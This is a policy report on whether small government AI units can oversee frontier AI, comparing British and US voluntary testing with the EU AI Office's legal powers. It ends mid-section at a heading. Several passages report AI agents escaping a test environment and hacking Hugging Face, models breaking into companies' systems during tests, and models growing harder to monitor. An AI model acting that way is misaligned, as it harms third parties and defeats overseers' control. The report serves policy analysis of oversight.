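# Can Small Coordinating Units in Government Oversee Frontier AI?

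## Line authority, coordinating units and what oversight requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks for their users. The companies that develop these models mostly decide for themselves when and how to release them. Many governments now want a say in those decisions, and many have given the job to a small unit: an AI minister without a department, a council of senior officials, a task force beside the prime minister, or a safety institute (a state body that tests models for dangerous abilities). Most of these are coordinating units, which advise, convene or monitor others but cannot command them.

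People disagree about whether a small coordinating unit can exercise real oversight. Some think expert staff and a direct line to the head of government are enough. Others think real oversight requires legal power over developers. A third group would keep the unit small but give it a few specific powers, such as the right to delay decisions until it has reviewed them.

Frontier AI is hard to oversee for three reasons. There are few developers, so one company's refusal to cooperate leaves a large gap in oversight. In May 2026 the US government had testing agreements with only five (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI), as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Findings also go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that, on hacking tasks, the leading models that anyone can download match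 closed models only four to seven months older. Finally, the company that built an unreleased model holds most of the evidence about it.

### Line and staff authority

Line authority is the right to give binding orders down a chain of command. A minister has it over a department's officials. Advisers and planners have staff authority, which means they inform the person in command, but their advice binds nobody until that person adopts it.

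The classic treatment is *Papers on the Science of Administration*, which Luther Gulick and Lyndall Urwick edited in 1937. Colwell's *The Big List Of Gulick And Urwick Quotes* reproduces its passage on the two ways to coordinate divided work. One is a structure of authority, in which superiors give orders to subordinates from the top of the enterprise to the bottom. The other is "the dominance of an idea", in which people share a purpose clearly enough to fit their own work to it without being told. Gulick thought that every effective enterprise makes heavy use of both, and that a large one could not run on structure alone. A coordinating unit can use only the second method unless someone with line authority lends it that authority.

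Gulick also sat on the Brownlow Committee, which President Franklin Roosevelt appointed to study how one person could direct more than a hundred agencies. The committee's *Report of the President's Committee on Administrative Management* (1937) contains an almost pure design for staff authority. The president would get perhaps six aides with "no power to make decisions or issue instructions in their own right". They would collect what the departments knew before a decision and make sure every department concerned heard about it afterwards. The committee expected the aides to be more effective the more restraint they showed.

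An accountant in a city's school department, for example, might report to an educator. The city's finance department knows far more about accounting than the educator does, but it cannot order the accountant to change his methods. It can advise him or raise the matter with the educator, who has line authority over him and may not listen.

In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), the political scientist Herbert Simon attacked Gulick's rule that nobody should take orders from more than one superior. He thought no real organisation had ever worked that way. If a line officer follows the accounting department's rules for requisitions, he is under its authority on requisitions, whatever the organisation chart shows. Simon defined accepting authority as letting someone else's decision guide you regardless of your own view of its merits. By that definition, a unit with no formal powers could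 have a good deal of authority if people habitually follow its decisions.

Simon saw that when two parties disagree, they fall back on the formal chain of command, and expertise from outside the chain drops out of the decision. He imagined a city training officer who supervises the police force's training officer on technical matters only. If the police chief objects, the chief wins, and the city officer's knowledge of training doesn't affect the outcome. Simon's evidence was thin (he cited the common frustration of such supervisors at having no sanctions to apply), though Gulick had offered none.

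John Ries, writing in 1964 about the management of the US armed services, thought the powerless staff was a convenient myth. In the extract that appears in Acquisition Talk's *Staffs set up a hierarchy within a hierarchy* (2019), he points out that a commander who follows staff advice is using legal authority to carry out the staff's judgment. A staff whose advice nobody took would have no reason to exist. Line officers understand this, so they resist new staff plans regardless of merit, because each plan threatens their own position. Ries also warns that growth undermines the case for having a staff, which is that a small group close to the chief, with no interests of its own, sees the whole picture. A large, specialised staff has its own bureaucracy to manage and loses that view. He had military general staffs in mind, which are much bigger than any AI unit, but the warning applies to a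 unit that hopes to gain influence by hiring.

### Two gaps that people confuse

Critics often call an AI unit "toothless" without specifying whom it lacks power over. It may lack authority over other departments, regulatory power over developers, or, as in many units, both. A unit without authority over other departments can only recommend, for example, that the health ministry secure hospital computers against a new kind of attack. Regulatory power is the legal right to compel a company to disclose, change, delay or stop something, with penalties if it refuses.

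The gaps are separate because a body can close one without closing the other. A regulator that can fine a company usually has no authority over the defence ministry, and a minister who commands thousands of officials still needs a statute to make a developer hand over a model.

A president or prime minister can do much about a unit's lack of authority within government by moving it closer or telling departments to cooperate with it, but new power over companies normally takes legislation. In October 2026 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the report, a White House official gave coordination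 problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. The move might well solve those problems, but it would not oblige any developer to submit a model for testing.

The literature is fairly consistent on the second gap, the lack of enforcement powers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) contrasts the UK and US institutes, which lacked regulatory powers, with the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and already had means of enforcement. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls the limits of the early British, American and Japanese institutes structural, because none could compel a pause in deployment or impose a sanction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI publishes for anyone to use, gives only partial protection where no institution has the authority to act on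 the results, even though the software would survive a reorganisation of the institute.

Good standing inside government can make up for some of the regulatory power a coordinating unit lacks. A unit with no power over companies may persuade a department to use the power it has through purchasing or existing law. Developers may also cooperate voluntarily because they expect the state to legislate or punish if they don't, an effect political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy. Much of the disagreement among the three camps is about how much missing power good standing can make up for, which is an empirical question.

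### Five functions of oversight

Oversight means getting information, judging it, requiring changes and making sure they happen. For a government, it consists of five functions. Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, and no one outside the company knows it can.

1. **Obtain information and model access.** Somebody in government has to get hold of the model before release, along with the developer's own test results and preferably a version with the safeguards off. Tests of this kind by an outside body are called pre-deployment testing. Access can rest on a voluntary agreement or on a legal demand.
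2. **Assess.** Specialists run the model against realistic hospital systems and decide whether what they see is dangerous or merely impressive. This takes skilled people, computing power and time, and no legal power whatever.
3. **Require a change or a delay.** The government tells the developer to fix the safeguards or postpone the release. A unit without regulatory power can make the same request in the same words, and the developer is free to decline.
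4. **Enforce the requirement.** Someone checks that the fix works, which means getting access a second time, and penalises the company if it released the model anyway.
5. **Bring other departments to act.** The health ministry has to get hospitals to repair their software. This matters even when the developer does everything right, because a rival's model may have the same ability a few months later.

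The lack of regulatory power limits a coordinating unit most in the third and fourth functions, and also in the first once a developer stops cooperating. The lack of authority over departments limits it in the fifth. Assessment is the only function a unit can perform with expertise alone, provided it has something to assess.

Requiring one body to do all five would be too strict. Even in long-established fields of regulation, legislatures, ministries, agencies, courts and standards bodies usually share the work, and the American type of agency that sets rules, monitors and punishes is the exception. A small unit that only tests models could be a good part of a working system, provided its findings reliably reach somebody who can require a change and who then acts. If the hospital finding appears in a well-written report three days after release, the government has researched the model without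 overseeing it.

### What a small unit has to work with

The British political scientist Christopher Hood offers a way to take stock of a unit's means. Hood (1983), in *Tools of Government*, looked at both how government gets information and how it acts upon the world. He traced both to four basic resources, and revised the scheme with Helen Margetts in 2007. IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association, defines them:

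- Information, which Hood calls "nodality": a position at the centre of social and information networks.
- Legal authority: the legitimate power to command or prohibit.
- Money ("treasure"): funds, or goods that government can exchange like money.
- Organisation: a stock of people, skills, land, buildings and technology.

Hood calls the instruments a government uses to take in information "detectors" and those it uses to change something outside itself "effectors". The same resource can serve as either. An official can use legal authority to demand a company's test results or forbid a release, and can use money to buy a study or pay for a repair.

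A small AI unit's greatest strength is usually information. The US standards agency NIST houses one such unit, and its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISSI as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. Staff in that position can compare the models of several competing developers, which nobody inside one company can easily do. But governments have to compete for a central position. Margetts made this point about the internet in a 2007 lecture, according to notes on the blog ICTlogy (2007), and it applies even more to frontier AI, because the developer knows the model first and best.

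A small unit can have substantial organisational resources for its size. The AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its own computing resources.

A unit may have enough money for its own research and some grants but no influence over what other departments spend, which is a serious weakness in a coordinator. A 1937 passage in Colwell identifies the services that cut across departments (planning, budget and personnel) as the main means of coordination. An AI unit typically has a share only in planning.

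Legal authority is what it most often has none of. NIST describes CAISSI's work in terms of voluntary standards and voluntary agreements.

A typical small unit thus has decent detectors and weak effectors. Its staff can still change behaviour with information, for example by warning a developer about a flaw, briefing a minister before a decision, or publishing a result that customers will read. People who think expertise and access are enough are in effect betting that information will be a sufficient effector.

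As IPPA notes, Hood's scheme treats government as a black box and looks only at how government deals with society. This is an important limitation here, because any functioning state has all four resources but divides them among its departments. The finance ministry has the money, another department has the legal powers, and the AI unit has to persuade each of them to use what they have.

### The main kinds of unit

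Britain has recent examples of a coordinating minister and a taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced in July that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would attend Cabinet and lead a new AI Taskforce. The taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office announced no legal power over developers for either the minister or the taskforce. The best-known American example of a council is the White House AI Council, a group of senior officials that President Biden set up by executive order in October 2023 to coordinate federal agencies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

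| Kind of unit | Example | Obtain information | Assess it | Require change or delay | Enforce | Bring departments to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI minister | UK Minister for AI | By asking | With other bodies' experts | No | No | By argument in Cabinet |
| Council | White House AI Council, 2023–2025 | From member departments | In discussion | No | No | By agreement among members |
| Task force | UK AI Taskforce | By asking | With its own or borrowed experts | No | No | With the prime minister's backing |
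| Safety institute | UK AISI | By agreement with developers | Yes, its main work | No | No | By advice |
| Regulator | EU AI Office | By legal demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | By persuasion |

These categories describe formal functions, and actual influence can differ. A minister whom the prime minister trusts may get more out of a developer with one phone call than a timid regulator gets with a statute, and a council has to meet to coordinate anyone. One person can also hold both kinds of role. In October 2026, Reuters reported that President Trump had made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep the US ahead in AI. Clayton can give orders to the staff of his own intelligence office, but the czar title does not by itself let him give orders to the Commerce Department.

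## The view that expertise and closeness to the head of government are enough

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has made one of the fullest public cases for overseeing frontier AI without new legal powers. At a hearing of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, the MP Chi Onwurah asked him whether the government planned to put UK AISI on a statutory footing. He replied that the institute's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to reform its design. He also said that regulators enforce existing law after models are released, while the institute works with developers before release (hearing transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

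He held to this in August, days after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. He told Paul Sandle of Reuters that he cared about outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". He would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public.

American officials hold a looser version of this view. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the audit reports. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and suggested that about ten people would watch over the whole effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He called the accord "morally binding", and the White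 House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the accord as a positive step in many ways (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

Trump's reason was that the models are so complex that outsiders struggle to get into them. Narayan's case depends on the opposite belief, that a government can hire people who understand the models well enough to test them. Chris Fall's view was closer to Narayan's. As director of the unit that became CAISSI, he called independent, rigorous measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

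At the February hearing, Onwurah also pointed out that AI affects every department, and Narayan agreed. But he could vouch for the state of regulation only within his own department, and he did not know what powers the government's digital service had to enforce AI standards on the others. Closeness to the prime minister, the second part of the view, is supposed to solve this problem because a prime minister can put pressure on any department. By August, Narayan was in the Cabinet. According to *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026), the new AI Taskforce borrows from Britain's Covid-era taskforce.

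### Speed, staff, trust and flexibility

A head of government can set up a small unit in months, with an announcement and money from an existing budget, whereas a new regulator usually needs a consultation, a bill and a vote. UK AISI opened in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Narayan's written answer to Parliament (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But plans that avoid legislation can also stall. In August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described a stalled draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of frontier developers, which needed no vote in Congress.

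A unit with the leader's backing can also hire outside normal civil service pay and grades. This helps because pay usually follows rank, and the person who can break a model's safeguards may be 27 with no management experience. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI has brought top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. This is a good argument for flexible hiring, but it doesn't show that the unit should lack legal powers. Narayan himself told the committee that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had greatly increased its hiring of machine learning engineers.

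The argument about trust bears more directly on powers. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help someone attack a hospital. If the developer tells a body that can fine it, it has supplied evidence against itself, so its lawyers will want to hand over only what the statute requires. If it tells a partner, it gets free help from skilled testers and a chance to fix the problem quietly. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as serving both sides. Whittaker explains in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that governments learn about the risks and developers get help with security.

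One drawback of partnership is that the government keeps quiet about testing. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked which companies had given the institute early access to their latest models, Narayan answered that the government gives no running commentary on testing. This discretion may well encourage developers to be candid, but it also stops outsiders from checking how candid they are. Narayan's best evidence is that Britain and the United States, which both rely on agreements, are the only countries with early access to nearly all Western frontier models. But both also started early and hired well, and most of the developers are American, so the evidence doesn't show how much of that access comes from being a partner.

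Finally, binding rules written early may lock in the wrong tests. Narayan told the committee that "static forms of regulation" may be a poor fit for AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball. Computing thresholds are one example. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. California and some other US states set the line for a "frontier model" at 10^26, ten times higher. At a Japanese government meeting in October 2026, one expert objected that the computing needed would fall over time, so the law should also be based on what a model can do, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Law Review* (2026).

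This is a reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but it is a much weaker objection to a general right to demand access, because a legislature can grant that right and let specialists choose the tests.

### Connecting the regulators that already exist

Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, and ministers do not think it needs one. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), Narayan argued that the state should regulate most AI "at the point of use". Harm arises in particular uses, such as hiring, lending or talking with a child, and some regulator usually already has authority over them. Data protection and equality law cover automated decisions about jobs and credit, competition law covers algorithms that collude on prices, and the Online Safety Act covers many chatbots. These regulators may not understand the models, but a small expert unit can give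 them the knowledge they need to use their powers. UK AISI, for example, often talks to Ofcom.

This approach is attractive because Parliament has already granted the powers, the courts have tested many of them, and a new AI regulator would have to learn about banking, medicine and broadcasting from scratch.

Questions at the February hearing exposed the weak points. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which British regulators could block an AI system before deployment if they saw serious risks. Narayan could name only the conditions that data law sets for automated decision-making. He said most other regulators check compliance afterwards. Onwurah asked whether anyone had finished the analysis of regulatory gaps that an earlier committee had requested in 2023, and Narayan said he had not seen any such review. He did report that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act. By May 2026, according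 to Westminster Brief, ministers had legislated for new powers to bring them under it.

Regulation at the point of use is an awkward fit for frontier models because some of the danger comes earlier. The Anthropic break-ins, for example, happened during testing. Narayan answers that UK AISI covers this stage. But developers give it access voluntarily, so the sector-regulator argument relies on their goodwill at the stage where the regulators' own powers are weakest.

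### The shadow of hierarchy

The best-known explanation in political science for why a company would cooperate with a body that can't force it to is Fritz Scharpf's "shadow of hierarchy". As Kazama recounts, Scharpf used the phrase in the 1990s for a condition under which self-coordination works. People bargain differently when an authority can impose a result.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, add that the threat's effect depends on how likely companies think the unwelcome law is and how much they think it would hurt them.

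A simple inequality captures the logic. Suppose a developer that refuses to cooperate faces a probability *p* of a law that would cost it *L*, and that cooperating lowers the probability to *q*. Cooperation costs *c* and brings other benefits *b*, such as free security testing. A developer that cares only about cost will cooperate if:

*c* < *b* + (*p* − *q*) × *L*

If the law would cost $100 million and cooperation cuts its probability from 30% to 10%, the threat makes up to $20 million of cooperation worthwhile. Several predictions follow:

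- Cooperation weakens when the threat fades. If the government rules out legislation, *p* and *q* both fall to zero, and the developer does only what free testing and a good reputation are worth to it.
- A law that is certain to pass gives no leverage either, because cooperating no longer averts it.
- Expensive requests fail first. Lending a model to testers for a week is cheap, while delaying a release in the middle of a race is not.
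- A government with a small market casts a short shadow, since the company has less to lose there.

The threat of legislation also does not work on a company that wants the law. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that by September 2026 some technology chiefs were asking for regulation, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to regulate.

The European cases that Héritier and Lehmkuhl collected mostly fit this pattern. PVC makers regulated themselves because they feared legislation, and the paper industry because it feared stricter legislation. Nobody in government kept up the pressure while the companies carried out their promises. The plastics scheme worked poorly, and the paper scheme did better because companies had strong market reasons to comply. A split inside the European Commission had also weakened the threat, since its environment officials wanted a law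 and its enterprise officials preferred self-regulation. In energy, by contrast, the Commission never dropped the threat of legislation and could use it to break deadlocks.

Evidence from Germany supports this. Töller found that most of the "self-obligations" German industries took on resulted from hard bargaining with government, often under a more or less credible threat. But a threat isn't always enough. Meyer studied companies that move freight by several kinds of transport and found that self-regulation failed even though the Commission's threat to legislate was very credible and public bodies had a good deal of control over the process.

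If the theory holds for AI, Narayan's voluntary system works partly because he refuses to rule out a law. The threat of a law is weaker in the United States. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that his government would not limit AI development, although the signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn their steps into law over time. The plastics case suggests that, under those conditions, getting promises from companies at the signing is easier than holding them to those promises afterwards.

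### What happened in Japan and India

Japan's AI law, in full force since September 2025, relies almost entirely on coordination. It set up a headquarters that the prime minister leads and every minister belongs to, so the body is about as close to the head of government as it can be. Article 16 lets the government gather information, investigate cases of harm, and give companies guidance and advice. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are asked to cooperate with government policy, but neither article carries a penalty.

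Fourteen months later, the government was preparing to add penalties to the AI law. At the first meeting of a working group on the law, on 28 October 2026, members said that voluntary information-gathering worked only in some places and that some disclosure might now have to be required by law. They also noted that Article 16 applies to harm that has already happened, so it was doubtful that officials could request reports on a danger that was still only likely. Sector laws were of little use while companies were developing and experimenting with models. On 11 November, officials proposed safety duties, reports to the state, formal recommendations, and orders with penalties for disobeying them. An outline of the bill followed on 27 November, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

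In the proposal, Japan's officials divided AI by capability and type of risk. They saw a strong need for new binding rules only where highly capable AI poses certain specified risks, and would keep existing laws and guidelines for everything else. So they still accept the sector-regulator argument for most AI, but no longer accept it for frontier AI, which is the subject of this report.

In India the change came faster. In April 2026 a newly formed coordinating body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was already set to argue for a unified legal framework for AI companies, according to Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026). The government had said that a law covering all sectors was unnecessary at that stage. By 23 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now justified one, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI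 Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). On 8 October he had promised a consultation paper within a month, but it still had not appeared on 6 December. Officials attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

Supporters of voluntary coordination can point to the delay, which shows how hard it is to write rules for a technology that keeps changing. They could add that Japan's year of coordination helped its officials learn where they needed a law. This is a reasonable defence of coordination as a first step, but supporters who make it concede that coordination was not enough. The Japanese discussions, however, focused more on rising danger and gaps in the law than on any developer's outright refusal.

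### What would count against the view

If developers restrict access after a government rules out legislation, they had been granting it because of the threat of legislation, and expertise and closeness to the head of government were not enough by themselves. If developers maintain access even when no law is in prospect, the view is stronger than the shadow of hierarchy would predict.

Other findings would be plainly damaging:

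- Developers welcome testers but decline to delay a release or make an expensive fix when the testers find something serious.
- A regulator that can demand information learns as much from developers as a voluntary partner does, or more. The argument about trust would then fail.
- An expert unit warns a sector regulator about an unreleased model, and the regulator turns out to have no power to act before release.
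- Departments stop answering the unit's calls once the prime minister or president who backed it leaves office or loses interest.

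## The view that oversight requires legal powers over developers

Narayan and his critics agree that a developer holds most of the evidence about its unreleased model. Narayan concludes that government should therefore stay on good terms with the company, while his critics conclude that government needs a legal right to the evidence, because a body that relies on the developer's permission sees only what the developer lets it see.

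### Why permission may not be enough

If the developer whose new model can exploit flaws in hospital software has only a voluntary agreement with testers, its managers decide which version the testers get and when. They may send the finished product with its safeguards on, though testers would learn more with the safeguards off. If the model arrives five days before release, testers have enough time to find an obvious danger, but probably not one that takes skilled people two weeks to find. The managers also set the terms, such as whether the testers can see the company's own results and what the testers may publish. Even a company acting in good faith will tend to offer whatever access causes it the least trouble when it is racing its rivals.

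A developer can also know about a problem long before anyone else. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue. A tester relying on voluntary cooperation would have learned of this in May only if OpenAI had chosen to disclose it.

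UK AISI depends on developers to invite it back. If it embarrasses one with a harsh report, it might not get to test the next model, and there are only a handful of developers to test. Its staff therefore have a reason to word a finding gently, or to tell the company privately and leave the finding out of the public version. This is an inference from incentives, and it is hard to check because outsiders can't tell a softened finding from a mild one. A regulator with a right of access can be blunter, although regulators also grow close to the companies they supervise.

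The part of the argument that seems hardest to answer is that the developers that most need testing have the most reason to refuse it. A careful developer loses little by being tested, but a careless one, or one whose model has done something alarming, can expect a delay, an expensive fix and bad publicity. The cost of cooperating (*c* in the previous section's inequality) is therefore highest for the developers that most need testing, and a voluntary system could sign up five companies out of six and still miss most of the danger.

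Defenders of voluntary testing could reply that a refusal is informative. If customers and ministers assume the worst of any company that declines, every company with a reasonably safe model has a reason to accept. But this works only if people know which companies declined, and British ministers will not tell them. Ministers can draw the inference privately, but they still have no power to hold back the release.

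The argument shows that some body in the oversight system needs legal power over developers, at least for cases where a developer refuses to cooperate. It does not show that a body without such power cannot oversee, since one body can do the testing while another compels developers to comply.

### Who wants legal powers

British parliamentarians have repeatedly raised the idea of giving the AI Security Institute legal powers. In March 2025, an MP asked about regulatory powers that could include safety testing and enforcement. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems, as Parallel Parliament records. Asked in July about statutory powers for the institute, she said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).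 In October, Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the House of Lords the same answer to a question about "binding regulatory functions". Because that answer covers only "most" systems, it leaves room for an exception, most obviously for frontier models.

In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

Campaigners in the EU want the Commission to use the legal powers it already has. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders that the regime's credibility "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).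 In a second letter in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to follow up requests for information with stronger powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### The powers of the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the main working example of oversight backed by legal powers over developers. It is part of the European Commission, which formally holds the powers and exercises them through the Office. The AI Act sets out five powers, and the Commission can start with the mildest and move to stronger ones.

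Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation for the rest of oversight, since officials who do not know what a model can do cannot tell whether its developer is meeting its duties. The Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. If a developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the developer for failing to respond, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

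Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient, or when the Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, formally warns of a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can demand access through an API (the interface other software uses to reach a model) or other technical means, including the source code, according to the official summary of the European Commission's *Article 92*. A draft of the detailed rules also listed the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and the infrastructure that hosts it (Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*). The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026. They protect developers by letting them see the file and comment on preliminary findings before any fine (Future of Life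 Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

Article 93 gives the Commission the next two powers. It can require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, which is the power a voluntary tester most obviously lacks. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so officials who want to stop a release have to act before it happens.

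Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules on models, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model or failing to take a measure it has required.

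These powers apply even to the least cooperative company. Most of the large developers have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that helps them show they comply with the Act. Meta has not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares. But the duties come from the Act, so a company that refuses to sign still has to meet them and show in some other way that it does.

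### Whether enforcement began on time

The European Commission confirmed that the AI Office could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

EU legislators had just postponed other parts of the Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law of 8 July, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). High-risk systems are uses of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and their rules are separate from those for frontier models. The amending law did not change the start date for enforcement on general-purpose models.

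The developers' duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. That year is a useful test of what a legal duty achieves without a penalty. Developers had to publish a summary of their training data, but Euractiv reported that many published only cursory information or none, and that some did not answer the Commission's informal questions about copyright. In August 2026 the Commission sent formal requests on copyright to more than 30 companies.

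This supports the argument from compulsion, because writing a summary is a much smaller burden than delaying a release, and many companies still didn't do it properly. But developers had a special reason to hold back, since a detailed list of training data could help authors and publishers sue them. They might be more forthcoming about safety, where they gain something from talking to experts.

Before August 2026, the Commission's access to models also depended on what developers offered. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that once the new powers took effect, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" (Pisonero Hernández).

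### Which powers the Commission has used

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models that pose systemic risks got additional questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients, but said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

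The summer's incidents led the AI Office to question OpenAI and Anthropic more closely. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relayed in October in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk noted that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

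The Commission has publicly used the first of its five powers. It has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a required measure, a restriction or a fine on a model developer.

The best evidence so far for the value of compulsion is that two companies volunteered documents that officials found insufficient, even though the companies wanted to look cooperative and knew the regulator could now fine them. A body without legal powers could have asked again, but the companies could have declined to provide more. It is less clear whether the formal requests produced much better answers. The follow-up questions in November might mean that the replies left gaps, or that officials had learned enough to ask better questions.

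One incident offers some evidence on Narayan's worry that developers will tell a regulator as little as they can. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office as well as to the public (Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, nevertheless complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The report to the AI Office suggests that the prospect of fines does not stop developers from disclosing incidents, but one case can't settle the matter, especially one that OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet.

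### Models that are still in testing

The Act is weak before models are released, when UK AISI does some of its most valuable work. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market, as Huxiu explains. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was in an internal test. According to Constantin, lawyers told reporters that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act.

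Other lawyers read the Act more broadly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume the Act does not apply to a model just because it stays in-house. Recital 97 of the Act gives this reading some support, because it exempts a developer's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to run a service it sells could come under the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that is only being tested.

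News coverage has not always reflected this uncertainty. When the powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release. The Commission may have this power, but its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are the first test of whether it does. Reporting duties are also uncertain. Herbosch argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

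If the narrow reading is accepted, UK AISI could examine unreleased models that the EU has no right to see, as long as developers agree. That comparison is awkward for supporters of legal powers. But the fault lies in one statute, and legislators can fix it by making the duties start with training or internal use. It does not show that legal powers in general cannot reach unreleased models.

### California and New York

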